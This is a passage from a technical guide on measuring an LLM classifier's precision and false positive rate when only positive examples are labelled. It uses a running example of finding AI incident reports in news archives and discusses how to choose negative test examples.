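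Claesen and colleagues also describe two models whose order by AUC reverses when the assumed prevalence rises from 0% to 10%. The first model's AUC rises from 72.5% to 75.5% and the second's from 73.2% to 74.7%. The correction by Jain and colleagues cannot reverse the order, because it applies the same increasing function to both models. At 10% prevalence it would give 75.0% and 75.8%. The reversal probably comes from a rule in the ranking method. If the assumed number of positives above a cutoff exceeds the number of articles there, the method counts all those articles as positives and moves the remaining positives below the cutoff. Claesen and colleagues note that this can happen only if the assumed prevalence or recall is too high, so a reversal is a reason to doubt those inputs.

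### Choosing between two prompts

Teams often want to know which of two prompts is better, which takes less information than measuring how good each one is. Suppose the original prompt has a recall of 90% and flags 4.2% of the corpus, while a stricter prompt has a recall of 80% and flags 2.5%.

Lee and Liu, in *Learning with Positive and Unlabeled Examples Using Weighted Logistic Regression*, derive a criterion for such cases. Let p be precision, π the prevalence in the whole corpus and θ the share of the corpus flagged. The true positives are a share p θ of the corpus, and also a share r π, so p/π = r/θ. Multiplying both sides by r gives:

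p r / π = r² / θ

The team can measure everything on the right-hand side. Since π is the same for every prompt, the prompt with the highest r²/θ has the highest product of precision and recall. Lee and Liu point out that r²/θ behaves much like the F-measure, which is also high only when precision and recall are both high. A program that flags everything has an r²/θ of 1.

The stricter prompt scores higher, at 0.64/0.025 = 25.6 against 0.81/0.042 = 19.3 for the original. Comparing r/θ for the two prompts is also useful, because the ratio between these values equals the ratio of the prompts' precisions. The stricter prompt is 32/21.4 = 1.49 times as precise, whatever the prevalence. Its actual precision is 80%, against 53.6% for the original, but the team can't calculate either figure without knowing the prevalence, π.

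The stricter prompt misses 50 more incidents than the original but produces 290 fewer false alarms, or about six fewer for each additional missed incident. If the team considers missing an incident worse than reading six irrelevant articles, the original prompt is better despite its lower score.

Lee and Liu tested their criterion on about 20,000 messages from 20 online discussion groups, treating each group in turn as the positive class. They used it to choose among four settings of a classifier. With 30% of the positives unlabelled, the chosen settings had an average F-measure of 0.754, against 0.757 for the best settings in hindsight. With 70% unlabelled, the figures were 0.659 and 0.675. However, they had hidden the labels at random, so SCAR held by design. The second classifier from the first section, whose prompt relies heavily on database cases, scores 20.5 on the criterion against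 the original's 19.3, although its true precision and recall are both lower. The criterion can therefore rank a worse classifier higher if that classifier has been fitted to the list of known positives.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, recommend two other measures for this purpose. The first, proxy accuracy, adds 2 π r to the share of documents that the classifier rejects. It equals true accuracy plus π, so it ranks classifiers in the same order as true accuracy. For the original prompt it is 0.045 + 0.958 = 1.003, and subtracting the prevalence of 0.025 gives the correct accuracy of 97.8%. The stricter prompt has a proxy accuracy of 1.015 and a true accuracy of 99.0%. Proxy accuracy requires an estimate of prevalence, but the order of the two prompts would reverse only if more than 8.5% of the corpus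 were positive. The stricter prompt's results rule out a prevalence above 3.1%, because the 80% of positives it finds must fit within the 2.5% of documents it flags.

Proxy AUC is the uncorrected AUC against the pool, and can be calculated without knowing the prevalence. Wang and colleagues prove that, for both measures, the classifier with the higher expected proxy score has the higher true score. This result applies to expected values, so small samples can still rank classifiers in the wrong order. It also assumes that the labelled positives are representative.

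The two measures can also rank prompts differently. Proxy AUC is higher for the original prompt (0.936 against 0.893) because it gives recall and the false positive rate equal weight. A gain of ten points in recall therefore outweighs a false positive rate that is 1.5 points higher, even though those 1.5 points are 290 articles. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, one method tuned by proxy AUC on a set of images reached an AUC of 92.6% but an accuracy of 50.0%, because it ranked the images well but flagged them all. Proxy AUC is therefore a poor way to choose a prompt whose yes or no answers the team will use directly.

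Some uncorrected measures can mislead badly. *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning* (Ramola, Jain and Radivojac) describes a case where a quarter of the unlabelled pool is positive and a quarter of the labelled positives are actually negative. If the whole pool is counted as negative, accuracy peaks at 90%, with a threshold so strict that the classifier flags almost nothing. True accuracy peaks at 86%, with a moderate threshold. Balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) and the Matthews correlation coefficient (the correlation between the predicted and true classes) peak at the correct threshold even without correction.

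### Whether the positives came out of the pool

The value of a also depends on how the team obtained its positives. Wang and colleagues distinguish two settings. In the one-sample setting, someone labels some of the positives in a corpus, and the unlabelled pool is the rest of that corpus. In the two-sample setting, the positives come from elsewhere, and the pool is a random sample of the whole corpus.

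The worked example is a one-sample case, because the 300 listed articles were in the corpus of 20,000 and the team took them out. If c is the share of positives with labels, the prevalence left in the pool is:

a = (1 − c) π / (1 − c π) = 0.4 × 0.025 / 0.985 = 1.015%

If the listed articles had come from an outside database and were still among the unlabelled documents, a would be the full 2.5% and q would be 4.2%. The formula would again give a false positive rate of 2%.

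Mixing the two settings produces large errors. If a team knows from another source that 2.5% of such articles report incidents and applies this figure to its depleted pool, it estimates a false positive rate of 0.7% instead of 2%, and a precision within the pool of 78% instead of 32%. The team can avoid these errors by converting the prevalence or by putting the labelled positives back before counting.

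Wang and colleagues found the same confusion in research on training classifiers. They compared 17 PU learning methods on two image and two tabular datasets. Methods designed for two samples did worse on one-sample data, and often improved when the researchers returned the labelled positives to the unlabelled set during training. This change raised a standard method's accuracy from 80.2% to 85.9% on one version of an image dataset. No method was best on every dataset and measure. They also note that many earlier studies tuned their methods on data with known negatives, which PU learning is meant to do without.

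### Estimating the prevalence from the data

Sometimes the prevalence is known from outside the dataset. Claesen and colleagues give the example of diabetes, where health insurance records miss many patients but the medical literature gives the overall rate. No such figure exists for AI incidents in news archives, so the team must estimate the prevalence from its own data.

Most methods use the same reasoning that limited the pool to 633 hidden positives. If 90% of the labelled positives belong to a group of articles with some feature in common, then 90% of the hidden positives should too, and they cannot outnumber the pool articles in that group. Each group therefore gives an upper limit on the prevalence a, and a group with few negatives gives a tight limit. For instance, if 30% of the labelled positives but only 69 pool articles score above 0.95 on some ranking, the prevalence is at most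 (69/19,700) / 0.30 = 1.17%, or 230 hidden positives.

The limit equals the true prevalence only if some group contains positives and no negatives. Jain and colleagues note that without some such assumption, the data determine only an upper bound on prevalence. The assumption is doubtful when even the clearest incident reports resemble some commentary or fiction about AI. If it is false, the estimate is too high, and so is the precision that the team calculates from it.

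*Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (Kumar and Lambert, 2023) describes PULSCAR, a method of this type for data that satisfy SCAR. PULSCAR trains a model to separate labelled positives from the pool, then draws a smooth curve of the scores in each group. It scales down the positives' curve until it fits under the pool's curve, and the scaling factor is the estimate of *a*. On simulated data with a true prevalence of 10%, the estimate was 10.7%.

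They tested PULSCAR against four other methods at prevalences from 1% upwards. Its estimates were close to the true prevalence, but on data satisfying SCAR they were always too high, by a larger proportion at low prevalences. One competing method, DEDPUL, estimated at least 2% when the truth was 1%. In the worked example, that error would move the team from the true row of the table to the 2% row and raise estimated precision from 54% to 74%. Few researchers have tested such methods at prevalences of 5% or less, where most searches for rare documents take place.

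When SCAR fails, a single estimate of the number of hidden positives can be far too low. In the skewed example, articles from large outlets are 92% of the list but only half of the 200 hidden positives. If the method treats the list as representative, it assumes that the 100 hidden large-outlet articles are 92% of the hidden positives, which gives a total of about 109 instead of 200.

The PULSNAR method avoids this by dividing the labelled positives into clusters, using the features that best separate them from the pool. It estimates the prevalence of each cluster's type separately, then adds the estimates. In the example, it would ideally estimate 100 articles for each type. Kumar and Lambert tested it on data with five types of positive, which were equally common among the labelled cases but in the ratio 1:2:4:8:16 among the hidden ones. Unlike the other methods, PULSNAR gave estimates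 close to the truth at every prevalence.

This procedure has limits that matter for incident reports. A type of positive that never appears on the list adds nothing to the total, so the estimate may be too low. The user must also decide beforehand whether SCAR holds, because the procedure always finds at least two clusters. In the main simulation, each type had 400 labelled examples, far more than the 25 local and non-English articles here. The tests used tables of numbers and categories, so a team working with news articles would first have to convert the text into numerical features.

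In *Evaluating the Quality of Positive Unlabeled Learning Methods*, Kumar, Schneider and colleagues propose a check that needs no new labels. They remove the labels from some known positives, return those documents to the unlabelled pool, and run the estimator again. Removing 100 of the 300 labels, for example, should raise the unlabelled positives from 1.0% to 1.5% of the corpus. They repeat this with different numbers of labels and plot the estimated share against the removed labels' share of the corpus, which should give a line with a slope of one. An estimator that goes from 2% to 3% has a slope of two, which suggests that its estimates are double what they should be. The check exposed the biases of four estimators on simulated and benchmark data. It can't reveal a bias in the list of known positives, since all the articles returned to the pool come from that list.

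### Getting a ranking from a language model

The rank-based bounds, the AUC correction and the prevalence estimators work best with scores. An LLM that answers only yes or no provides one operating point, a single pair of recall and false positive rate. The formulas for f and precision still apply to that point, but the team cannot see how a stricter or looser threshold would change recall and the false positive rate.

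The team could ask the model to be stricter. Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025), in *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, told two small models from 2024 that one type of error had worse consequences than the other. The models judged whether sentences were grammatical and whether a study's abstract supported a claim. Asking for higher precision did not work, and asking for higher recall worked only on the grammar task, where it raised one model's recall from 55% to 66% and lowered its precision from 87% to 75%. Rewriting the definition in the prompt may work better than describing the consequences of errors, but the team would have to measure r and q again for each version.

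Yoon and colleagues instead produced a ranking by having the model compare documents in pairs, as in a chess tournament:

1. Give every document a rating of about 1,000.
2. Pair up the documents, and ask the model which of each pair is more likely to be positive.
3. Raise the winner's rating and lower the loser's. The change is larger when the result is surprising, as in the Elo system for chess players.
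4. Repeat with new pairs until the ranking stops improving, which took 10 to 20 rounds.

A team can compute an AUC from the ranking and use any rating as a threshold. On the task about scientific claims, the weaker model's F-measure rose from 0.50 with yes or no answers to 0.67 with the best threshold, and the stronger model's rose from 0.70 to 0.75. Part of the gain may come from the researchers choosing the threshold on the same labelled data they used to score it. A team without negatives could choose the threshold by Lee and Liu's criterion, using documents that it then leaves out of the evaluation.

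Each round takes roughly as much compute as classifying every document once. For the full corpus in the worked example, 10 to 20 rounds would take 100,000 to 200,000 comparisons, and with random pairing about 95% of them would be between two negatives. Running the tournament on the 300 labelled positives and 1,000 random articles from the pool would take 6,500 comparisons for ten rounds, which would be enough to estimate the AUC. It would provide little information about precision at a strict threshold, because the sample would contain only about ten hidden positives.

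### How researchers have tested these methods

Most of the evidence for PU methods comes from data in which the negatives were already known. Saunders and Freitas found that 42 of the 51 articles in their review used "engineered" data. In those studies, researchers took a fully labelled dataset, hid some of the positives among the negatives, and compared their results with the original labels. Twelve articles used genuine PU data, three of which also used engineered data.

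Researchers create engineered PU data by hiding some known positives among the unlabelled cases. They can then check an estimate against the truth, which is not possible with genuine PU data. But a method that works on artificially hidden positives may fail on real ones, and researchers usually choose the hidden cases at random. Saunders and Freitas also criticise the narrow range of conditions tested. Nine of the 42 studies tested only one proportion of hidden positives, which varied between studies from 15% to all but one case, and nine others tested only two or three proportions. Accuracy was the second most common measure, used in 19 articles, although it is a poor measure when positives are rare. Nine studies with genuine PU data aimed to find a short list of promising cases, for which precision matters most, but only four of them reported precision.

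Newer methods still rely on engineered data. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a small neural network that is trained on simulated datasets and can classify a new set of unlabelled cases without further training. On 20 datasets made from fully labelled ones, it beat four standard methods on average AUC and accuracy.

For a more demanding test, a team can take a fully labelled collection close to its task, such as a systematic review with complete screening records, and hide the positive labels unevenly. For instance, it can keep most of the labels on highly cited papers and remove most of those on obscure ones. The gap between the estimated and true precision then gives a rough idea of how far to trust the same formulas on articles that nobody has labelled.

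## Choosing where the negative examples come from

Without an outside estimate of how many positives the pool contains, the formulas in the last section allow any precision within the pool from 0% to 100%. A team therefore needs documents it knows to be negative. It can draw them at random from the pool, or use documents that curators rejected or that failed an earlier filter. It can also look for near misses that resemble the positives, borrow documents from another collection, or edit positives until they no longer qualify. The same classifier can have a false positive rate of 0% on one of these sources and 50% on another.

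### Writing the definition first

A document is negative only relative to a definition, so the team has to write the definition before it picks any negatives. For the worked example, the definition might be: "The article reports a specific event in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did." Some types of document will still be borderline, such as laboratory safety tests, reports on the trial that followed an incident, and opinion columns that mention incidents in passing. The team should record a ruling and an example for each type.

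Evaluators who decide borderline cases after seeing the classifier's answers will be tempted to settle them in its favour. Suppose 60 of the 390 false alarms are reports of safety tests. Deciding afterwards that safety tests count as positives would raise measured precision from 53.6% to 60.7% without any change to the classifier.

*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) recommends wording criteria so that people can assess them reliably, and notes that some criteria concern only a paper's language, date or publisher. A simple program should apply those criteria to the whole corpus before negatives are chosen. Otherwise, a genuine incident report that fails only on its date is counted as a negative, and the classifier is penalised for flagging it.

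It also helps to list things that look like positives but do not count. Macalaba, Solatorio and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents*, searched World Bank and UN refugee agency documents for mentions of datasets. Their rules accept surveys, registries and censuses, and exclude projects, organisations, analytical methods, narrative publications and administrative tools. Under these rules, an LLM rejected the "Annual Mindanao Displacement Dashboard" because it is an information product, not a dataset. The test set should contain near misses of each excluded type.

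### A random draw from the pool

The simplest source is a random sample of the pool. If the team labels a random 1,000 of the 19,700 articles, about 10 will be hidden positives and 990 will be negatives. The classifier will flag about 20 of the negatives, which gives a false positive rate of 2.0%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 3.1%. The sample contains each type of negative in roughly the same proportion as the pool. No other source gives a direct estimate of the classifier's false positive rate in the corpus.

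Ordinary documents can produce most of a classifier's false alarms, even if they look uninformative. Macalaba and colleagues tested their final model on 1,706 passages, of which 545 mentioned a dataset. In those 545 passages, 89.5% of the mentions it extracted were correct. Precision fell to 74.1% over all the passages, because those that mentioned no dataset produced 144 of the 217 false alarms. For World Bank project documents, precision was 100% on the 7 passages that mentioned a dataset and 31% on all 129.

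If the team assumes that all 1,000 sampled articles are negative, it will measure a rate of about 2.9%, the same error as when it counted the whole pool as negative. Biologists who predict which proteins interact accept a similar error. Their databases list pairs that interact, but hardly anyone records pairs that don't, so the usual negatives are random pairs with no known interaction. Neumann, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *On the choice of negative examples for prediction of host-pathogen protein interactions*, defend this practice because interactions are so rare that very few random pairs will interact.

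In a cheminformatics study by Lan and colleagues, simulations showed that treating unreported interactions as negative did more damage when the data contained more true interactions. This supports the idea that the shortcut does less harm when positives are rare. They also used real data on 203 drugs, in which the reported interactions with one set of proteins averaged 3.1%. On nine of ten tasks, a method that tried to recover the unreported interactions was more accurate than one that counted them as negative, but the gain was only one to four percentage points, and results varied by more than that between runs.

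However, Lan and colleagues tested the assumption on the data that their models took as input. Their test labels still relied on it, because they treated unreported interactions with a second set of proteins as negative and kept those least like the positives. They recognised that some of these labels might be wrong, so they also reported the F-measure, which they said focuses on positive labels. The F-measure doesn't solve the problem, because it includes precision, which falls when a correct prediction of an unreported interaction is counted as a false positive.

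The main weakness of a random draw is that it contains few difficult cases. Labelling 1,000 articles gives only about 20 false alarms to learn from, and labelling 200 would give about four.

### Documents that curators rejected

A curator's rejection is better evidence that an article is negative than its absence from a list, because absence implies a negative only if the list is complete. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests whether LLMs understand this difference. One question asks whether a conference published a paper with a certain phrase in its title, and supplies titles without the phrase, taken either from the master index of the proceedings or from a digest of highlights. An incident database is like the digest if nobody has read the rest of the corpus, but closer to the master index for articles that its editors read and rejected.

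In the worked example, the team could ask the database's editors for the submissions they rejected. In systematic reviews, the equivalent is the papers that reviewers excluded. Huotala and colleagues had to read each review in full to learn how it recorded its decisions, and then check that the number of papers in the data files matched the number in the published article. They could not use files that contained only partial titles or that did not separate the first stage of screening from the second.

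Documents that curators rejected can be used to test whether the classifier agrees with experts about material that looked promising enough for someone to submit it or for a search to return it. They are usually harder to classify than random articles. But curators also reject documents for reasons unrelated to the category. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to measure how far to trust AI agents, lists "unavailable full text" among its reasons for exclusion. An incident database may turn down an article because it already lists the event, even though the article is a true positive. The team should keep only rejections whose recorded reason would also exclude the document under its own definition.

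Curators also make mistakes. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes a paper on time pressure and improvisation in software teams that two human screeners missed and two LLMs identified as relevant. *Causes of mortality in humanitarian crises requiring coordinated response*, the protocol for a forthcoming review, cites an estimate that one person screening abstracts alone misses about 13% of eligible studies. At that rate, if a search returned 1,000 papers and 100 were eligible, the screener would reject 913 papers, including 13 eligible ones. A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would flag 45 of the 900 ineligible papers and about 12 of those 13 eligible ones, so its measured false positive rate would be 6.2% rather than 5%.

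Positives can also be mislabelled. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* re-examined the labels from a Cochrane review wherever all ten runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 contradicted the human decision. Two reviewers changed five labels, all from "include" to "exclude". The review's rejected papers therefore appear to have been labelled correctly, at least where the models were unanimous.

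### Documents that failed an earlier filter

Many pipelines, like RiskNet's, begin with a keyword filter that discards a huge number of documents. A sample of these can reveal positives that the filter missed, but it is a poor test of the classifier, which never receives these documents in real use. Most of the documents RiskNet's filter discards do not mention AI, so almost any classifier would reject them. If the team added 1,000 of them to its random draw and the classifier flagged none, the measured false positive rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.0%.

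Lin and colleagues used negatives of this kind deliberately. Two annotators had to label each work in their bibliography as core, background or excluded. All 574 works had already passed screening, so none could correctly be labelled excluded. Lin and colleagues therefore added 143 unrelated papers as negative controls. They took these from four of the databases they had searched for the review, and removed anything about LLMs, agents, uncertainty, calibration or confidence. A third annotator, with a suggestion from an LLM, settled disagreements. All 143 controls ended up labelled as excluded.

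The published counts show how the controls changed the results:

| | 574 works in the bibliography | All 717, with the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators chose the same label | 433 (75.4%) | 537 (74.9%) |
| Agreement expected by chance | 54–56% | 42.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44–0.47 | 0.565 |
| Specificity, first annotator | undefined | 126/143 (88%) |
| Specificity, second annotator | undefined | 121/143 (85%) |
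| Specificity after disputes were settled | undefined | 143/143 (100%) |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It is (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the share of cases on which two people agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Without the controls, most labels were "background", so the annotators would often have agreed by chance. The controls made the labels more varied, which lowered e and raised kappa by about 0.1 even though the annotators agreed slightly less often. The kappa of 0.565 therefore overstates how well the annotators could tell core papers from background.

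One annotator or the other accepted 39 of the 143 controls as core or background, which is a lot for papers chosen to be irrelevant. Controls can also reveal problems with a classifier. If it flags several articles about gardening, the prompt or the program that reads its answers is probably faulty. If it flags none of 143, the 95% interval for its false positive rate on such articles runs from 0% to about 2.5%.

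But a classifier that flagged every article mentioning AI would also reject all the gardening articles. Negatives like these, which barely resemble the positives, are called easy negatives. Lin and colleagues say that their controls do not measure precision on borderline candidates. Harder negatives were apparently available, because 684 papers entered full-text screening and only 574 works were in the bibliography. Papers rejected after a full read would have been a much better test of how the classifier handles borderline cases.

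### Near misses

A hard negative is a true negative that closely resembles a positive, such as an article about a lawsuit over AI that harmed nobody. One way to find candidates is with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts have similar numbers:

1. Compute an embedding for every article in the corpus.
2. Score each pool article by its similarity to the closest labelled positive.
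3. Rank the pool by this score.
4. Draw a random sample from the top 1,000, excluding articles already in the random draw.

A keyword search also works, such as one for articles that mention both AI and an injury. Either way, the sample tests whether the classifier can distinguish incidents from the things most easily mistaken for them.

The difficulty is that hidden positives also resemble positives. The article closest to a known incident report is often another newspaper's report of the same event. In the worked example, the ranked pool might look like this:

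| Similarity to the labelled positives | Hidden positives | Negatives | Negatives flagged | True false positive rate | Rate if every article counts as negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest 200 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 65% |
| Next 800 | 60 | 740 | 148 | 20% | 25% |
| Remaining 18,700 | 40 | 18,660 | 202 | 1.1% | 1.3% |

Half of the 200 articles closest to the positives are incident reports. A team that used all 200 as hard negatives without labelling them would count 90 correct answers as false alarms. Articles further from the positives are less likely to be mislabelled as negatives, but they are easier to classify. The fourth step therefore samples from a wide band instead of taking the closest 200.

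Search engines provide the best evidence on how common the problem is. Their training data usually pairs a query with a relevant passage and some hard negatives, passages that a search system ranked highly but nobody marked as relevant. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to look for relevant passages among the hard negatives in several popular datasets, and GPT-4o to check what it found. In MS MARCO, a large set of web search questions, 326,301 of the 485,823 training examples had at least one hard negative that GPT-4o judged relevant (67%, although the figure in the paper's text is up to 56%). In SciDocsRR, a dataset of scientific papers, it was about 3%. MS MARCO is especially vulnerable because its annotators saw only a few passages per question, and all other passages counted as irrelevant by default.

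These percentages count queries with at least one bad label. The share of individual passages with wrong labels is much lower, because 58% of the affected examples across all the datasets had only one bad label, and an MS MARCO query has about 25 hard negatives. GPT-4o's judgements are also debatable. Three people labelled 670 of the pairs, and their agreement with GPT-4o had a kappa of only 0.39. For a question asking whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* is a food magazine, GPT-4o wrongly accepted a passage about *Food & Wine*.

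Other researchers have found similar contamination. *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2025) filtered out over 20% of its initial hard-negative candidates as probable positives. Macalaba and colleagues ran an extraction model with a very low threshold on World Bank project documents, and GPT-4o then reviewed the 203 candidates, accepting 58 (29%) as genuine mentions of datasets and rejecting 145. Half of the rejected candidates were titles of projects or programmes, and another 17% were administrative software and monitoring systems, which shows what the extraction model was confusing with datasets.

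Candidates can also come from documents that a model has flagged. *SciLitBench* (2026), a benchmark for literature reviews, describes a group of LLM configurations that screened 40,981 unlabelled records. People then read every record the group had flagged, accepting 1,767 and rejecting 2,398. The rejected records are hard negatives with human labels, which are scarce. But the group wrongly flagged every one of them, so its false positive rate on them is 100% by construction. A similar model would do almost as badly, and one with different weaknesses would look better than it is. Testing a classifier on its own rejections has the opposite problem, because its false positive rate on them is always 0%.

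One response is to remove the doubtful cases. *ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to extract any text that might answer the query from each hard negative, and then to rank the extracts. Passages that ranked above the known relevant one became positives, those that ranked below it but contained some sort of answer were deleted, and those with no answer stayed as negatives. This improved the search models trained on the data. In a test set, however, the same step would remove the borderline documents that the classifier is most likely to get wrong, making its false positive rate look too low. The team should label borderline articles by its written rules and keep them.

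Another response is to choose negatives as unlike the positives as possible. *Predicting protein-protein interactions using high-quality non-interacting pairs* compared several ways of choosing non-interacting pairs of yeast proteins. Accuracy was 74.2% with random pairs and 94.3% with pairs chosen for their dissimilarity to known interactions. The paper treats higher accuracy as a sign of a better negative set. Neumann and colleagues think such gains mostly reflect an easier test. In their experiments, all the models, even a simple one that counted three-letter fragments of each protein, were nearly perfect when the negatives had to be very unlike the positives. With random pairs, the simple model did little better than chance. They accept the practice for training data, though they doubt it helps. In a test set, they say, it makes the problem "easy by construction".

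### Documents from another collection

The team could also take its negatives from a different collection, such as a dataset of sports or business news. This makes sense if the team plans to run the classifier on that collection. Otherwise, the positives and negatives will differ in ways that have nothing to do with AI incidents. For example, the positives might be long newspaper articles from 2023, and the negatives 100-word agency summaries from 2016. A classifier could then separate them by length or date. Features like these, which indicate the class but aren't part of its definition, are called shortcuts.

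Researchers met this problem when testing whether an outsider can tell which documents an LLM was trained on. They compared documents known to be in the training data with others collected later or by a different method. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that a method with no access to the model should have an AUC of 50% on such a test, but that such methods scored higher on the datasets in use. On some datasets, they could do so just by working out whether a text dated from before or after 2023. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) corrects for this by running the same test on a model trained on entirely different data and counting only the accuracy above that baseline.

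A team can check its own test set in a similar way by training a simple classifier to separate positives from negatives using only length, date, outlet and formatting. An AUC well above 0.5 on articles held out of training means that a classifier could use these features as a shortcut. The team can also try a classifier that only looks at individual words. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found that 100 words or word fragments were enough to detect personal information with an F-measure of 0.988, while the F-measure for toxic language stayed near 0.51 even with 20,000. A high score from a word-based classifier is harder to interpret, because words like "crash" and "injured" are legitimate evidence of an incident, so the team has to look at which words the classifier relies on.

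Shortcuts can arise within a single collection too. *Drug Target Identification with Machine Learning* found that a model trained with random negatives made many false predictions for proteins with a lot of known interactions. Those proteins appeared often among the positives and rarely among the negatives, so the model learned to favour them. The researchers corrected this by choosing negatives so that each protein and each drug appeared equally often in both classes. The incident team could likewise match its negatives to its positives by outlet, year and length. The matched set would not have the same mix as the corpus, so it should supplement the random draw.

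How much a shortcut affects the score depends on whether the classifier has learned from labelled examples. A fine-tuned classifier, which has been trained further on such examples, can learn the shortcut if its training negatives come from the same collection as the test negatives. It then scores well on the test but raises far more false alarms on the real corpus, where the shortcut is useless. A few-shot classifier, which sees a handful of examples in its prompt, has a smaller risk of the same problem. If all the "yes" examples are long articles and all the "no" examples are short summaries, the model may infer that length matters.

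A zero-shot classifier gets only a description of the category, so it cannot learn from labelled examples that short summaries are negative. Its score can still be misleading, because the other collection may be easier, or because a short text may contain too little detail for the model to classify it as positive. Tuning the prompt on the test set can also introduce the shortcut, for instance through an instruction to "ignore brief summaries".

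### Edited and synthetic examples

The last source is the positives themselves. The team takes an incident report and changes one fact so that it no longer meets the definition. For example, it might replace a hospital algorithm that wrongly denied care with a human clerk, or rewrite the event as a forecast. The edited report has the same length, outlet and date as the original, so the classifier can't use those features to tell them apart. Comparing the classifier's answers on the two versions shows whether it applies that part of the definition.

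Macalaba and colleagues generated pairs of this kind. For example, "LSMS" counts as a dataset when it means the Living Standards Measurement Survey, but not in "the LSMS team coordinated the field operations". They used the pairs only for training and tested the model on real passages.

Edited examples cannot show how often the classifier errs in the corpus, because whoever designs the edits determines how hard the examples are. *FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images. It asked increasingly detailed questions, each with one element that was not in the picture and the rest true. One model correctly answered no about 80% of the time when the question mentioned a single object, and about 20% of the time for the most detailed questions.

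Their main benchmark also includes two safeguards that would work for text. First, they mixed the true item in with the generated negatives and asked a strong model to pick it out. If the model failed, they generated new negatives. This check matters for edited articles, because an article that still mentions the algorithm in a later paragraph may still be an incident report. Second, they gave credit only when a model answered both the true and the false version of a question correctly, so a model that always says no scores zero.

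Text written by an LLM also has a recognisable style, which can become a shortcut. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2026) studied a benchmark in which a search model must find a reworded version of a maths problem among 117,088 documents. An LLM wrote both the reworded problems and the near misses. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a small search model on LLM-written pairs made with the benchmark's own prompt, and another on pairs that algebra software had verified, with no LLM involved.

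On the benchmark's easiest level, the fine-tuned copy trained on LLM-written pairs ranked the right document first for 62% of the problems, 45 points more than the other copy's 17%. Its lead was only 10 points on real duplicates, which were competition problems printed in two languages. The original model, without fine-tuning, scored 8% on the benchmark but 85% on the real duplicates, where it beat both copies. Between half and two thirds of the 45-point lead came from training on LLM-written text of any kind, so using a different prompt to write the test examples would not remove this advantage.

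A classifier fine-tuned on synthetic negatives should be tested on real ones. If the test must include articles edited by an LLM, the team can have the same LLM rewrite some positives without changing the relevant facts, so that the LLM's style appears in both classes.

### Combining the sources and scoring each one separately

No single source shows both how often the classifier errs in the corpus and what kinds of article confuse it. A mixed set can do both, provided that the team records where each article came from and reports a separate false positive rate for each source. Suppose the team in the worked example collects 1,000 candidates and labels them all. It then runs the original prompt and the stricter one from the last section, which had 80% recall:

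| Source | Candidates | Positives found | Negatives | Flagged by original prompt | Flagged by stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the pool | 500 | 5 | 495 | 10 (2.0%) | 3 (0.6%) |
| Near misses from the closest 1,000 | 200 | 32 | 168 | 38 (22.6%) | 15 (8.9%) |
| Submissions that editors rejected | 100 | 10 | 90 | 27 (30.0%) | 12 (13.3%) |
| Edited positives | 100 | 6 | 94 | 47 (50.0%) | 45 (47.9%) |
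| Articles that failed a keyword filter | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| All sources | 1,000 | 53 | 947 | 122 (12.9%) | 75 (7.9%) |

The bottom row reflects the mix of articles the team chose, which doesn't match any real collection. That mix is why the original prompt's overall rate is 12.9%, more than six times its rate in the corpus. Replacing the edited articles with another 100 that failed the filter would reduce it to 7.9% without changing the classifier. Switching to the stricter prompt gives the same apparent improvement.

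The separate rows are more informative. The stricter prompt makes far fewer errors on near misses and rejected submissions, but only slightly fewer on edited articles. The team should check which edited articles it gets wrong. If most of them replaced the AI system with a person, the prompt probably needs to say more clearly that an AI system must be involved. The row for articles that failed the filter shows only that nothing is badly broken, so 100 of them is plenty.

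Only the first row estimates the false positive rate in the corpus, and its 95% interval for the original prompt is wide, from 1.1% to 3.7%, so the random draw should be the largest part of the set. The near misses can make the estimate more precise if the team weights each source by its share of the pool. That calculation belongs with the conversion of test scores into real-world precision.

The incident database did not list the 37 positives found in the random draw and among the near misses, so the team can use them to check whether the 90% recall measured on listed incidents also holds for unlisted ones. The 32 from the near misses were selected for their resemblance to listed incidents, so they are a weaker check than the five from the random draw, but five is too few to give a reliable figure.

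## Using a language model to label rejected documents as negative

At five minutes per article, one person would need about two weeks to read the 1,000 candidates from the last section, and most of a year to read the 19,130 pool articles that the classifier rejected. Many teams therefore use a second LLM, the labeller, to decide which candidates are negative, and score the classifier under test against its answers. Every mistake by the labeller affects the score, so the team needs to know how many mistakes to expect and in which direction.

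### The procedure

For the worked example, the steps might be:

1. Choose the candidates and record where each came from. Strip out anything that reveals the source or the classifier's answer.
2. Turn the written definition into a prompt that asks about each condition separately. Does the article report a specific event? Was an AI system involved? Did it harm someone, or nearly? For each question, the model answers yes, no or unsure and quotes a sentence as evidence.
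3. Mix in the 300 labelled positives. The share that the labeller accepts is an estimate of its recall.
4. Run the prompt several times on each article, varying the order of the questions.
5. Label an article negative if every run answers no to at least one question, and positive if every run answers yes to all of them. Mark the rest unsure.
6. Give the unsure articles to a person.
7. Save the model version, prompt, settings and date, along with every raw answer and the final label.

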